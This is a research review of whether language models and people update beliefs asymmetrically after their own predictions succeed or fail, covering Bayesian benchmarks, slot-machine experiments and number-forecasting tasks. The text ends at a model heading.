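# Do language models update beliefs asymmetrically after their own predictions succeed or fail?

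## What an asymmetric update is, and when it is an error

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can be used to forecast events. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that a central bank will leave its interest rate unchanged at the next meeting, but the bank cuts the rate. Someone then adds the news to the model's input and asks about the following meeting. The failed prediction should affect the new forecast. The subject here is how much it should affect it, and whether the model would have given a success the same weight.

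Some developers have built systems around this loop. *ForecastCompass* (2026) describes an agent (a model that gathers evidence and acts over several steps) that forecasts events from material available before they resolve. Once the outcome is known, the agent works through the question again to learn what the first attempt did well and badly. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that can compare outcomes with earlier forecasts and store the comparison for later sessions. A model that overweighted its successes would become more overconfident with each entry in such a memory, while one that overweighted its failures would drop sound methods after ordinary bad luck.

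In this report, a *belief* is the probability or expected value that a model assigns to something, and an *update* is the change in that belief after the model receives new information. *Outcome feedback* is information about whether a prediction came true or an action succeeded. A user's remark that an answer looks wrong is advice, not outcome feedback. Models can also revise forecasts without outcome feedback. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), agents forecast the same event on successive dates and may keep a notebook of their current assessment, but their context does not include the outcome.

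The usual standard for judging whether an update is too large or too small is the *Bayesian benchmark*, which is the update that probability theory prescribes given the prior belief and the reliability of the evidence. *Overreaction* means updating by more than the benchmark, and *underreaction* means updating by less. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a rule that represents this difference with a single parameter, which is 1 for a Bayesian, less than 1 for underreaction and greater than 1 for overreaction.

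The same person can overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. People updated too much when the signal was right less than 60% of the time and too little when it was right at least two thirds of the time, with the switch at about 64%. So an experiment that paired strong good news with weak bad news could produce an apparent asymmetry between good and bad news that was due only to signal strength.

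### Four contrasts

In a prediction market, people trade "yes" contracts, which pay one dollar if an event happens, and "no" contracts, which pay one dollar if it does not. Suppose a model believes an event is 60% likely and a "yes" contract costs 75 cents. A "no" contract costs 25 cents, but the model values it at 40 cents, so it buys "no". If the event then happens, the model loses the 25 cents it paid, even though it correctly predicted that the event was more likely to happen than not.

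A prediction is a hit if the outcome agrees with it and a miss if not. A *confirmation asymmetry* is giving different weight to evidence for and against one's own earlier choice or prediction. An outcome is a gain if it is welcome and a loss if not, and a *valence asymmetry* is giving different weight to good and bad news that is equally strong evidence. In the market example the hit was a loss, so a model with only a confirmation asymmetry and a model with only a valence asymmetry would err in opposite directions. Bayes' rule has no term for the payoff, so the payoff should affect the update only if its size is itself evidence. Psychologists have reported that people overweight good news about themselves, though Barron (2019), in *Belief Updating*, found no such effect for purely financial news.

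The direction of a revision, upward or downward, is a separate distinction. It depends on the *prediction error*, which is the outcome minus what the forecaster expected. If the outcome is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the error in the example above is 1 − 0.6, or +0.4, and the estimate for similar events should rise. If the model had instead given the event a 20% chance and correctly predicted that it would not happen, the error would have been 0 − 0.2, or −0.2, and the estimate should have fallen even though the prediction succeeded.

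Whose prediction it was can also affect the update. The market, which put the event at 75%, was also right, and was more confident than the model. If a model becomes more confident in an earlier answer because that answer was its own, it shows a *choice-supportive bias*. The way to detect this bias is to present the same answer attributed to another source.

These contrasts often coincide. If "yes" had cost 40 cents, the model would have bought "yes", and the same outcome would have produced the hit, the gain and the upward revision. An experiment that uses only such cases can show that an asymmetry exists, but not which kind it is.

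### Unequal updates that are correct

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.80, and a source that is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, reports on it. The prior odds are 4 to 1. A confirming report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, about 2.33, and a contradicting report divides them by the same number. The probability therefore rises to 0.903 after confirmation or falls to 0.632 after contradiction. The fall is about 17 percentage points and the rise only about 10, even though the two reports are equally strong evidence. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, each report moves the belief by 0.847.

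Comparing percentage points can also mislead in the other direction. A model that went up 10 points on confirmation and down 10 on contradiction would look even-handed, but it would be giving contradiction about two thirds of the weight it gives confirmation.

| Rule, from a belief of 0.80 | After confirmation | After contradiction | Share of the correct log-odds shift (confirmation, contradiction) |
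|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark | 0.903 | 0.632 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Even underreaction | 0.859 | 0.724 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Ten points either way | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.96, 0.64 |

Equal log-odds shifts are correct here only because the source is equally reliable for true and false claims. If a test instead comes out positive for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a positive result should triple the odds that a claim is true, and a negative result should divide them by seven.

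Statisticians often describe a belief about a rate, such as a model's own hit rate, with a Beta distribution. Beta(8,2) is equivalent to having seen eight hits and two misses, so its mean is 8/10, or 0.800. One more hit raises the mean to 9/11, or 0.818, while one more miss lowers it to 8/11, or 0.727. The miss moves the belief four times as far as the hit, and both updates are correct. The prediction errors were +0.2 and −0.8, and the *learning rate*, the fraction of the prediction error by which the expected value moves, was 1/11 in both cases. Studies of human learning often fit separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. For a model with a poor record, such as Beta(2,8), the pattern reverses, and a hit should move the belief four times as far as a miss.

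Log-odds would be the wrong scale for this second problem. Computed from the means, the log-odds shifts are 0.12 and 0.41, which are unequal even though both updates are correct. No single scale gives equal steps for a rational learner in every problem, so the benchmark has to be derived from the problem itself. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) uses the Beta rule for people's beliefs about how often an AI system will be right, and its standard setting is a prior equivalent to ten observations.

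That figure of ten matters because a stated mean does not reveal it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that would count as much as the belief does. Starting from no information about a coin, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both lead to a prediction of 0.5. One more head raises the prediction to 0.60 in the first case and 0.51 in the second. So two models that both state a hit rate of 80% may be right to react very differently to the same miss.

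When the reliability of the evidence is unknown, researchers can check the average update instead. A rational forecaster's expected update is zero, because it would already have made any change it expected. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, state that such a forecaster cannot predict the direction of its next update, which is slightly too strong. In the example of the 70% source, confirmation has a probability of 0.62, so a rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger, and the average change is zero. Augenblick and colleagues applied a related test to betting and financial markets, comparing the squared movement of beliefs with the drop in uncertainty. For a Bayesian the two are equal on average (both are 0.0174 in the example), and more movement than that indicates overreaction.

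Measurement noise distorts both tests. If one reading of a belief is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower, so a perfectly rational agent appears to keep overreacting. Akke and colleagues correct for this. Research on human optimism has had a similar problem. *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) showed by simulation that the method behind many reports of biased updating was unsuitable.

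Departing from the benchmark also does not always worsen performance. Bervoets, Faure and Renou show that some non-Bayesian updating outperforms Bayesian updating in classical learning problems. The benchmark also assumes that a model's true hit rate is fixed. If the rate drifts, recent results deserve more weight than Beta(8,2) gives them. An asymmetry is therefore an error when it remains after accounting for the prior, the reliability of the evidence and the possibility of change.

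### Reading a model's belief

There are three common ways to measure what a model believes, and they do not always agree. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. The second is to look at token probabilities. A token is a word or part of one, and before writing each token the model computes a probability for every candidate, so an experimenter can ask for T or F and compare their probabilities. Sometimes only some of these probabilities are available. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only those of the twenty most probable tokens. The third way is to have the model make a choice, such as placing a bet, and infer its belief from that choice.

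These readings can disagree severely. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a record of 64 coin tosses and then read its belief both as a token probability and as a stated estimate. The token probability followed the proportion of heads in the record with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect tracking, while the stated estimate barely changed. When they told the model the rate of heads directly, the estimate followed it and the token probability did not (slope 0.01). An experimenter who used only one reading would have concluded that the model ignored either the tosses or the stated rate.

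A model's choices can also conflict with the probabilities it states. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open forecasting questions, then had them bet at market odds. In every setting, each model bet on the side its own belief favoured at most 79% of the time, even though the stronger models had made no errors in the arithmetic of betting on a fair coin.

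Those models are old, and newer evidence is more favourable. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated probabilities in medical diagnosis. The models' decisions reflected some information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, but the gap was small in the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked each model 16 differently worded questions about every case, in kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. It then tested whether one hidden number per case could predict the answers. For the most capable models it could, with scores of 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalised form of AUROC, which measures how well a number separates two groups such as successes and failures (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A single stated probability had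 over 90% of that predictive power in the best models and clearly less in weak ones. Weaker models also often needed a higher probability before acting when the question was framed as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

Whether a model updates asymmetrically is separate from its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often events happen. Even a calibrated forecaster is wrong on about one in five of its 80% forecasts.

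Each way of reading a model's belief can also create or hide an asymmetry. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* that different beliefs can lead to the same action. In the market example, the model buys "no" at 25 cents whether it believes 60% or 40%, so a large update from one to the other would not change its choice. Stated numbers can be distorted by rounding. In the Beta(8,2) example, a model that answers in multiples of five percentage points would show no change after the hit, since 0.818 rounds to 0.80, but a visible drop after the miss.

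### Learning from text, and from having predicted

The learning discussed here happens in the model's context, the text it reads when it answers. Training changes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. *In-context learning* instead adds examples to the context and, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, leaves the weights unchanged. If the record of hits and misses is removed from the context, the model therefore loses what it learned from that record.

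This makes the wording of the record unusually important. Li and colleagues tested nine open models, from 8 to 397 billion parameters, and measured how many new observations carried as much weight as a record of 64 past coin tosses. The record was equivalent to 20 to 53 new observations when it listed every toss and 9 to 151 when it gave only the counts, and in the second case the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 for both formats. An apparent asymmetry between hits and misses could therefore arise only because one kind was listed and the other summarised.

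Making a prediction might itself change what a learner takes from an outcome, and there is some evidence that it does in people. In *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* (Vlasceanu, Morais and Coman, 2021), participants rated how strongly they believed a set of statements. Some then predicted a related statistic before seeing the true figure, while the rest saw only the figure, and everyone rated the statements again. *Psychologists have found that triggering large prediction errors helps to change false beliefs* (Dolan, 2021) gives an example in which the statement is about how fairly American justice treats minorities, and the question is how many times more likely a Black American is than a white American to go to prison for a similar crime. In samples of 704 and 1,073 people, larger prediction errors went with larger updates, and people who made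 large errors updated more than people who made no prediction. Both results held for Democrats and Republicans.

A Bayesian would show roughly the same link between error and update, since someone who guessed "twice" and learned "five times" has learned more than someone who guessed "four times". The comparison with people who made no prediction is more informative but still imperfect, because people were randomly assigned to predict but not to make large errors. Those who made large errors may have started with beliefs further from the evidence. The comparison is easier to run with a model. One copy predicts and then receives the outcome, while another copy with the same starting context receives only the outcome. The difference between their later beliefs measures the effect of having the prediction in the text.

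## Slot-machine experiments taken from human psychology

Psychologists often study learning rates with a pair of slot machines. Each machine pays out with a fixed, unknown probability, and the player chooses between them many times and sees the result of each choice. Choosing a machine amounts to predicting that it will pay more than the other, so each result tests the player's own prediction. In 2024 researchers gave language models a written version of this task and concluded that the models learned far more from wins than from losses. The result may not reflect a bias in learning, because the researchers observed only choices and had to infer the learning rates from them.

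### The task and the human results

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, had 50 people choose between abstract symbols that came in four fixed pairs. A win paid half a euro and a loss paid nothing. In two pairs, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In another pair both symbols won 25% of the time, and in the last both won 75%. Each pair came up 24 times, making 96 choices in all. Another 35 people played a version in which a loss cost half a euro.

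To get from choices to learning rates, the researchers used a model that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. It gives each option a value V, which is the payoff the player expects from it. After each result, the prediction error is δ = r − V, where r is the payoff received. The value of the chosen option then changes as follows:

- V becomes V + α₊δ if δ is positive
- V becomes V + α₋δ if δ is negative

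Here α₊ and α₋ are the learning rates for positive and negative errors. The original model has only one rate for both. A second equation, the *softmax* rule, turns values into choice probabilities. For two options A and B it is

P(A) = exp(βV_A) / (exp(βV_A) + exp(βV_B))

The *inverse temperature*, β, determines how consistently the player picks the option with the higher value. If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, a player with a β of 5 picks A 73% of the time, and one with a β of 20 picks it 98% of the time.

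Researchers can't observe V directly, so they look for the values of α₊, α₋ and β that make the player's choices most probable. They then check whether two learning rates explain the choices better than one, using a score that penalises the extra parameter.

Lefebvre and colleagues found that two learning rates fitted better than one on average. The rates were 0.36 for positive errors and 0.22 for negative ones in the first group, and 0.45 and 0.18 in the second. But a single rate was the better description for 25 of the 50 people in the first group, whose two fitted rates were nearly equal (0.45 and 0.41). The other 25 had rates of 0.27 and 0.04, so they barely reacted to losses. Sorting people by how much the second rate helps probably exaggerates this contrast, but a simple count of choices also separated the groups. When both symbols won 25% of the time, the asymmetric half chose their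 favourite 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. They did no worse when one symbol was better, choosing it 78% of the time against 74% for the rest.

When a player wins on a symbol they chose, the win is good news and also confirms their choice. Lefebvre and colleagues noted that they could not tell which of these mattered. To separate the two, Chambon, Théro and colleagues ran four experiments in which they sometimes dictated which option the player had to take (*Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, 2020). About a hundred people took part, according to a summary by the École normale supérieure in Paris, *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020). After free choices, people gave more weight to good results than to bad ones. After imposed choices, they weighted both equally, although the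 money at stake was the same. When people could also see what the other option would have paid, they learned more from that option's bad results than from its good ones. Chambon and colleagues therefore described the effect as a confirmation bias.

A 2022 review by Palminteri and Lebreton, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reports that fitted learning rates generally have the same asymmetry across different settings and species, not only in these two laboratories' human tasks.

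### Claude at the slot machines

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, repeated the human experiments on Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. The figures below come from their February 2024 preprint. The version they published that July lists the model as Claude-1.2 and has slightly different numbers, but the conclusions are the same. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

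The first experiment copied the task of Lefebvre and colleagues. The researchers told Claude in the prompt that it would visit four casinos 24 times each, that each casino had two machines, and that every machine paid either 50 cents or nothing. Before each choice, Claude received a list of all its earlier results, so any learning took place in context. The researchers ran the task 50 times and set Claude to always give its most probable answer. Claude tended to pick machines labelled I or U and avoid those labelled X, Y or Z, regardless of payouts, so the researchers removed these letters, chose labels at random from the rest and shuffled the order in which the machines appeared.

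Claude's choices improved over the task. The average reward it missed by not picking the best machine fell from 0.09 on the first visit to 0.05 on the last. The fitted learning rate was 0.87 when a reward was higher than expected and 0.10 when it was lower. In a direct comparison, the model with two learning rates received an average probability of 0.93, and the model with one rate received 0.07.

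In the second experiment, half of the casinos also revealed what the other machine would have paid. Each result was now a gain or loss of one point, and the two machines won either 90% and 60% of the time or 40% and 10%. Claude again learned more from positive errors for the machine it had chosen, but more from negative errors for the machine it had passed over. Schubert and colleagues then merged the four learning rates into two, one for results that favoured Claude's choice and one for results that went against it. This simpler model fitted better, with an average probability of 0.92.

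This result rules out the possibility that Claude overweighted every upward revision. It does not fully establish whether Claude favored evidence that confirmed its choice or news that was welcome, because a prize on the machine it did not choose is both evidence against its choice and unwelcome. The pattern also does not extend to every kind of feedback, since other experiments have found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them.

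The third experiment tested whether it mattered who had played. In half of the casinos, Claude made 40 choices of its own, and the record also contained 40 plays attributed to "someone else". For Claude's own plays, the rates were 0.35 and 0.08. For the other player's plays, a single rate was enough, as it had been for people after imposed choices. The evidence for a single rate is weaker than the evidence for the other findings. The single-rate version had an average probability of 0.77, where 0.5 would mean that neither version was preferred. The comparison could also miss a small asymmetry, because a second rate has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it.

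### What those learning rates imply

Suppose a machine pays a prize of 1 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. A win raises its value by α₊(1 − V), and a loss lowers it by α₋V. The two effects cancel on average when pα₊(1 − V) = (1 − p)α₋V, which gives

V = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

If the rates are equal, they cancel, leaving V = p, which is the correct value. With Claude's rates of 0.87 and 0.10, the estimated value of a machine that pays half the time fluctuates around an average of 0.87/0.97, or about 0.90 of the prize. One win raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.935, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.50.

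*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves a general form of this result. Learning with unequal rates leads in the long run to an *expectile*, an average that weights deviations above and below it differently.

The table applies the formula to the fitted rates for people and for Claude. The last three columns give the long-run value as a share of the distance from the worse result to the better one, so the correct entries are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

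| Learner | α₊ | α₋ | Machine that wins 25% | Machine that wins 50% | Machine that wins 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any learner with equal rates | same | same | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| People, all 50 in the first group | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| People, the asymmetric 25 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Claude v1.3, first experiment | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude v1.3, own plays in the third experiment | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

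Schubert and colleagues say the human bias is weaker than Claude's. That is true of the average person, but the asymmetric half of Lefebvre and colleagues' first group is close to Claude. The last two rows also differ considerably, even though they describe the same model. The third experiment had different payoffs, win rates and wording, any of which could have changed the fitted rates, so 0.87 and 0.10 should not be taken as fixed properties of Claude.

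The machines are in the right order in every row, so a learner this optimistic can still find the better one. But it underestimates the difference between them. In the first experiment, a true gap of 0.50 between the good and bad machines shrinks to 0.22. If Claude had used these values to decide whether playing was worth the price, it would have overpaid badly for the poor machine.

The published version of the study adds seven models to the first experiment: Claude-2.1, Claude-3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Meta's Llama-2. All of them had significantly higher learning rates for positive errors than for negative ones. Claude also showed the asymmetry when the researchers added a third or fourth machine to each casino or changed the size of the payoffs.

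Two of the four Llama-2 models had 7 billion parameters and two had 70 billion. One of each size had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. The gap between the two rates was 0.21 wider in the models with this training and about 0.27 narrower in the larger models. Four models from one family are weak evidence about the effect of size, but they give some reason not to assume that much larger models would behave like Claude v1.3.

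### Is it a bias?

Taken at face value, the fitted rates imply that the learner becomes far too confident in whatever it has chosen. Schubert and colleagues did not regard this as a defect. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to play the same tasks only to maximize reward. The network received its previous choice and result as input. Each training episode used new random win probabilities, so to do well the network had to learn about the machines within the episode, as Claude did within its prompt.

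After 5,000 episodes the researchers stopped changing the weights and analysed the networks' choices as they had Claude's. The networks earned more than either Claude or people. Their choices also showed all the same features, including the reversal for machines they had not chosen and the lack of asymmetry when the choice was forced. The networks had never processed human writing, so they could not have picked up the pattern from people. Schubert and colleagues concluded that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks.

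This result could mean either that an asymmetry helps a player earn more, or that the fitting method finds an asymmetry in good players that do not have one.

The first possibility has some support from simulated evolution. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) created populations of 1,000 artificial players, each with its own learning rates. In each of 200 generations, the players made 160 choices, then the worst 5% were removed and the best 5% were each copied once. The researchers ran this simulation 100 times in each setting. In six of the seven settings with stable win probabilities, the surviving players had a higher learning rate for positive errors than for negative ones in every run.

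The exception was a rich setting, where the machines won 45% and 95% of the time and this happened in only 36% of repetitions. It never happened when the two machines swapped win probabilities 31 times in 160 choices, a situation in which a player needs to notice quickly that its favourite machine has stopped paying.

The formula for the long-run value explains part of this. If the positive rate is four times the negative one, the gap between the values of machines that win 5% and 55% of the time grows from 0.50 to 0.66, which makes the better machine easier to recognise. For machines that win 45% and 95% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.22. But the gap also shrinks for machines that win 25% and 75% of the time, and the asymmetry evolved there too, so it must have another benefit. Presumably it also stops players from abandoning a good machine after an unlucky loss.

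These simulations are limited because they kept each player's learning rates constant, whereas a Bayesian's learning rate changes with experience. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, shows that a Bayesian who starts with no information about a machine has a learning rate of 1/(n + 3), where n is the number of results already seen from it. The rate is the same for wins and losses, but it falls from 1/3 for the first result to 1/26 for the twenty-fourth. Godara simulated Bayesian players in a task that revealed the results of both machines, then fitted the usual model with constant rates to their choices. The fitted positive rate was higher than the negative rate for the chosen machine, and lower for the other machine, although the players had neither bias.

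The error arises from how often players switch. Suppose a player has seen 12 wins and 6 losses on one machine and estimates the other machine's chance of winning at 0.55. A Bayesian would estimate the first machine's chance at 13/20, or 0.65. One more loss would lower that only to 13/21, or 0.62, so the Bayesian would stay. A player with a constant learning rate of 0.2 would go from 0.65 to 0.52 and would tend to switch. A model with constant rates can therefore reproduce the Bayesian's steadiness only if its rates are low for losses on the chosen machine and for wins on the other, and that combination is the confirmation bias.

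This makes the trained networks much weaker evidence for a useful bias. Schubert and colleagues cite work showing that networks trained in this way come close to Bayes-optimal play. If their own networks did too, the networks updated their beliefs symmetrically, and the fitting method created the asymmetry. Godara makes a related point about simulations in which biased players earn more. These simulations compare biased players with players who have a constant, unbiased learning rate, not with players whose learning rate falls as evidence accumulates.

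The question is still open for people. Godara compared models on human choices from an earlier experiment, and the Bayesian model had the best average score (22.1, with lower being better), ahead of the confirmation-bias model (23.3) and a model with a single constant learning rate (24.6). But the scores varied by more than 10 points from person to person. The Bayesian model also came first only because the score penalizes extra parameters and it has fewer of them. Without that penalty, the confirmation-bias model fitted better. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian and suggests that a mixture of bias and falling learning rates may describe them best.

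Some evidence that the bias is real in people also comes from brain activity. Lefebvre and colleagues' first group played in a brain scanner, and participants with a larger asymmetry had a stronger response to prediction errors in the striatum, part of the brain's reward system (a correlation of 0.43). The prediction errors in that analysis still came from the model fitted to participants' choices, so the evidence is not fully independent of those choices. The 2024 study of Claude has no comparable evidence. Schubert and colleagues suggest looking for it by disabling the parts of a language model that encode negative prediction errors, or by swapping them with the parts that encode positive ones.

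### Players that simply repeat themselves

Hoxha and colleagues' artificial players could also stay with a machine just because they had chosen it last time. Besides a value, each machine had a *choice trace* between 0 and 1, which rose when the player chose the machine and fell when it did not. The probability of choosing a machine depended on β times the difference in values plus a weight φ times the difference in traces. If the values are equal, the traces are 1 and 0, and φ is 3, the player repeats its choice 95% of the time, whether it has just won or lost.

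A researcher who fitted learning rates to this player without including the trace would mistake its repeated choices after losses for a very low α₋. Godara cites earlier work by Katahira in which a habit of repeating choices produced a false positivity or confirmation bias. Both processes seem to be at work in people. Hoxha and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nine data sets that found evidence for both asymmetry and repetition.

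Schubert and colleagues did not include a choice trace in any of the models they compared. This leaves another possible explanation for their third experiment, which seems to offer the best evidence that Claude treated its own results differently. Plays by "someone else" would add nothing to a trace of Claude's own choices, so a language model that learned equally from everyone's results but tended to repeat its own choices could also appear asymmetric on its own plays and symmetric on the other player's.

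Godara proposes an experiment that would help distinguish between these explanations. After the usual task, the player learns about a third machine and then chooses between it and one of the originals. If the original pays half the time and the new one pays 70% of the time, a Bayesian values the original at about 0.50 and takes the new machine. A player with Claude's fitted rates values the original at about 0.90 and keeps it. A player that merely repeats choices would know that the new machine was better but might still choose the original out of habit. An easier check with a language model is to ask it how often each machine pays. A stated estimate can be unreliable, but one near 0.50 for the original would be hard to reconcile with a value of 0.90.

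### GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek

In March 2026, Wang, Ward and Zhang reported a similar test of more recent models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model) in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. A "bandit" is a slot-machine task. The prompt cast the model as a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y to find gold. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt listed all earlier results. In one condition, both planets had gold 25% of the time. In the other, X had it 75% of the time and Y 25%. The researchers did 200 runs for each model and condition at each of four randomness settings, which ranged from one where the model nearly always gives its most probable answer to one where it often does not.

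In the first round, before they had any evidence, the models almost always chose X. After that they seldom switched to another option. The table gives results for the least random setting.

| Model | Equal planets: switched after a loss | Equal planets: runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet | Unequal planets: choices of the better planet | Unequal planets: switched after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
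| DeepSeek | 3% | 97% | 95% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3% | 95% | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 90% | 96% | 10% |

When the planets were equal, this stubbornness made no difference, and the models found gold in about 25 of 100 rounds, as any player would. It worked well when the planets were unequal. At their better settings, the three models found gold 73 to 74 times, close to the 75 that a player who always chose X would have found on average. Their initial preference for X helped because X happened to be the better planet. Wang and colleagues did not run the reverse case, in which a model would have had to overcome its initial preference.

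More randomness barely changed the pattern, except in Gemini. At the most random setting, Gemini chose the better planet only 65% of the time and found gold in only 50 rounds, down from 74. The researchers attribute this to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2% of its output, too few to explain the drop.

X always came first, so DeepSeek may have preferred it for its position or for the letter itself. Schubert and colleagues had excluded X and Y because Claude avoided them. The preference did not last the whole run. In the equal condition, DeepSeek settled on one planet in almost every run, but its choices divided about evenly between the two planets overall. Since it nearly always began with X, it must have switched to Y early in many runs and stayed there. Early losses therefore affected its choices, while later ones hardly did. A learning rate that falls with experience would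 produce this pattern, and so would a growing tendency to repeat choices. A constant low learning rate for negative errors explains it less well.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model, but with a single learning rate, so their estimates cannot show an asymmetry. The rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 for equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 for unequal ones. These estimates are not comparable with Claude's 0.87 because the two studies set up their models differently. For example, Wang and colleagues started every value at zero, so a loss at the start produces no prediction error, and a player in their model learns nothing from losses until its first win.

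In nearly every case, the inverse temperature β was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They interpret this as a real tendency to choose the better-valued option every time. But there is reason to doubt that the model fits. With a β of 5, a player that values a planet at its true 0.25 and an untried one at 0 would switch about 22% of the time, while DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses.

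Getting down to 3% would require a β of about 14, a value of about 0.70 for the chosen planet, or a strong enough choice trace. The value would settle at about 0.70 if the learning rate for wins were seven times the rate for losses. This is rough arithmetic based on average values, but it shows that the observed persistence is compatible with both a large learning bias and none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding a term for repetition might change the results.

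Their experiment therefore supports the 2024 behavioural finding but weakens its interpretation. Three newer models from different companies also stayed with their choices after losses, so the behaviour was not unique to Claude v1.3. But these models were already biased toward one option before any result and very rarely switched after wins or losses, which makes repetition a more plausible explanation than it was in 2024. Wang and colleagues have published the data from every run, so anyone could fit a model with two learning rates and a choice trace to the same 200 runs per condition and test whether the asymmetry remains.

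## Number forecasts repeated round after round

In the slot-machine experiments, researchers had to infer learning rates from choices. When a forecaster states a number in every round, researchers can directly compare each error with the next forecast. Three groups have run such tasks on language models, copying experiments on people. Most of the models gave too much weight to the latest number in at least some conditions, but it is much less clear whether they reacted to having been wrong.

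### Persistence, perceived and real

In *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), people repeatedly forecast a series of numbers, seeing the next value after each forecast. The details below come from an earlier version, *Overreaction and Working Memory* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2020). In the main experiment, 207 people recruited online began with a graph of 40 past values. In each of 40 rounds they forecast the next two values and then saw the first of them. More accurate forecasts earned more money.

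A computer generated each series with an *AR(1) process* (a first-order autoregressive process), in which every value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus a random shock:

x_{t+1} = ρx_t + ε_{t+1}

The fraction ρ is the *persistence* of the series. Each participant worked with one series, whose persistence was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The shocks had a standard deviation of 20, and the long-run average was 0. The best forecast is ρx_t for the next value and ρ²x_t for the one after it. When ρ is 0, past values don't help predict future ones, so the best forecast is always 0. When ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the latest value.

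To measure overreaction, the researchers fitted a line relating people's forecasts to the latest value. The slope of that line is the *perceived persistence*, the persistence that would make the forecasts correct. Suppose the true persistence is 0.2 and the latest value is 50. The best forecast is 10, but a forecaster with a perceived persistence of 0.6 overreacts and predicts 30, which is 20 too high on average.

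A second measure works even when the true persistence is unknown. Because people forecast two values ahead, they forecast each value twice, and the difference between the two forecasts is a revision. The researchers then fit

x_{t+1} − F_t = a + b(F_t − F_{t−1})

where F_t is the latest forecast of x_{t+1}, and F_{t−1} is the forecast of the same value made one round earlier. The left side is the forecast error. A rational forecaster's revisions do not predict its errors, so b is 0. A negative b means that outcomes tend to fall below the forecast after an upward revision and above it after a downward one, which is the usual sign of overreaction.

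Suppose the value before the 50 in the example was 0. The forecaster's earlier forecast was then 0.36 × 0, or 0. It now raises its forecast to 30, but the outcome will be 10 on average, so an upward revision of 30 leads to an expected error of −20. Over all possible histories, a forecaster with this misperception has a slope of −0.52.

People overreacted most when persistence was low. Their perceived persistence was about 0.45 when the true figure was 0, and close to 1 when the true figure was 1. They also overreacted more when forecasting further ahead. Afrouzi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 204 engineering and computer science students at MIT. Telling half of them that the series was an AR(1) process made no noticeable difference.

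Afrouzi and colleagues trust perceived persistence more than the slope b. A simple calculation supports them, since worse overreaction can bring the slope closer to zero. When the true persistence is 0 and the perceived persistence is q, the slope is −1/(1 + q²). This is −0.99 for a forecaster who slightly misperceives persistence (q = 0.1) and −0.50 for one who expects the latest value to repeat in full (q = 1).

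Random variation in the forecasts also makes the slope negative, because a forecast that is too high by chance makes the revision larger and the error more negative. With a persistence of 0, a forecaster who picked both forecasts at random from the same range would have a slope of −0.50.

### Qwen3-32B

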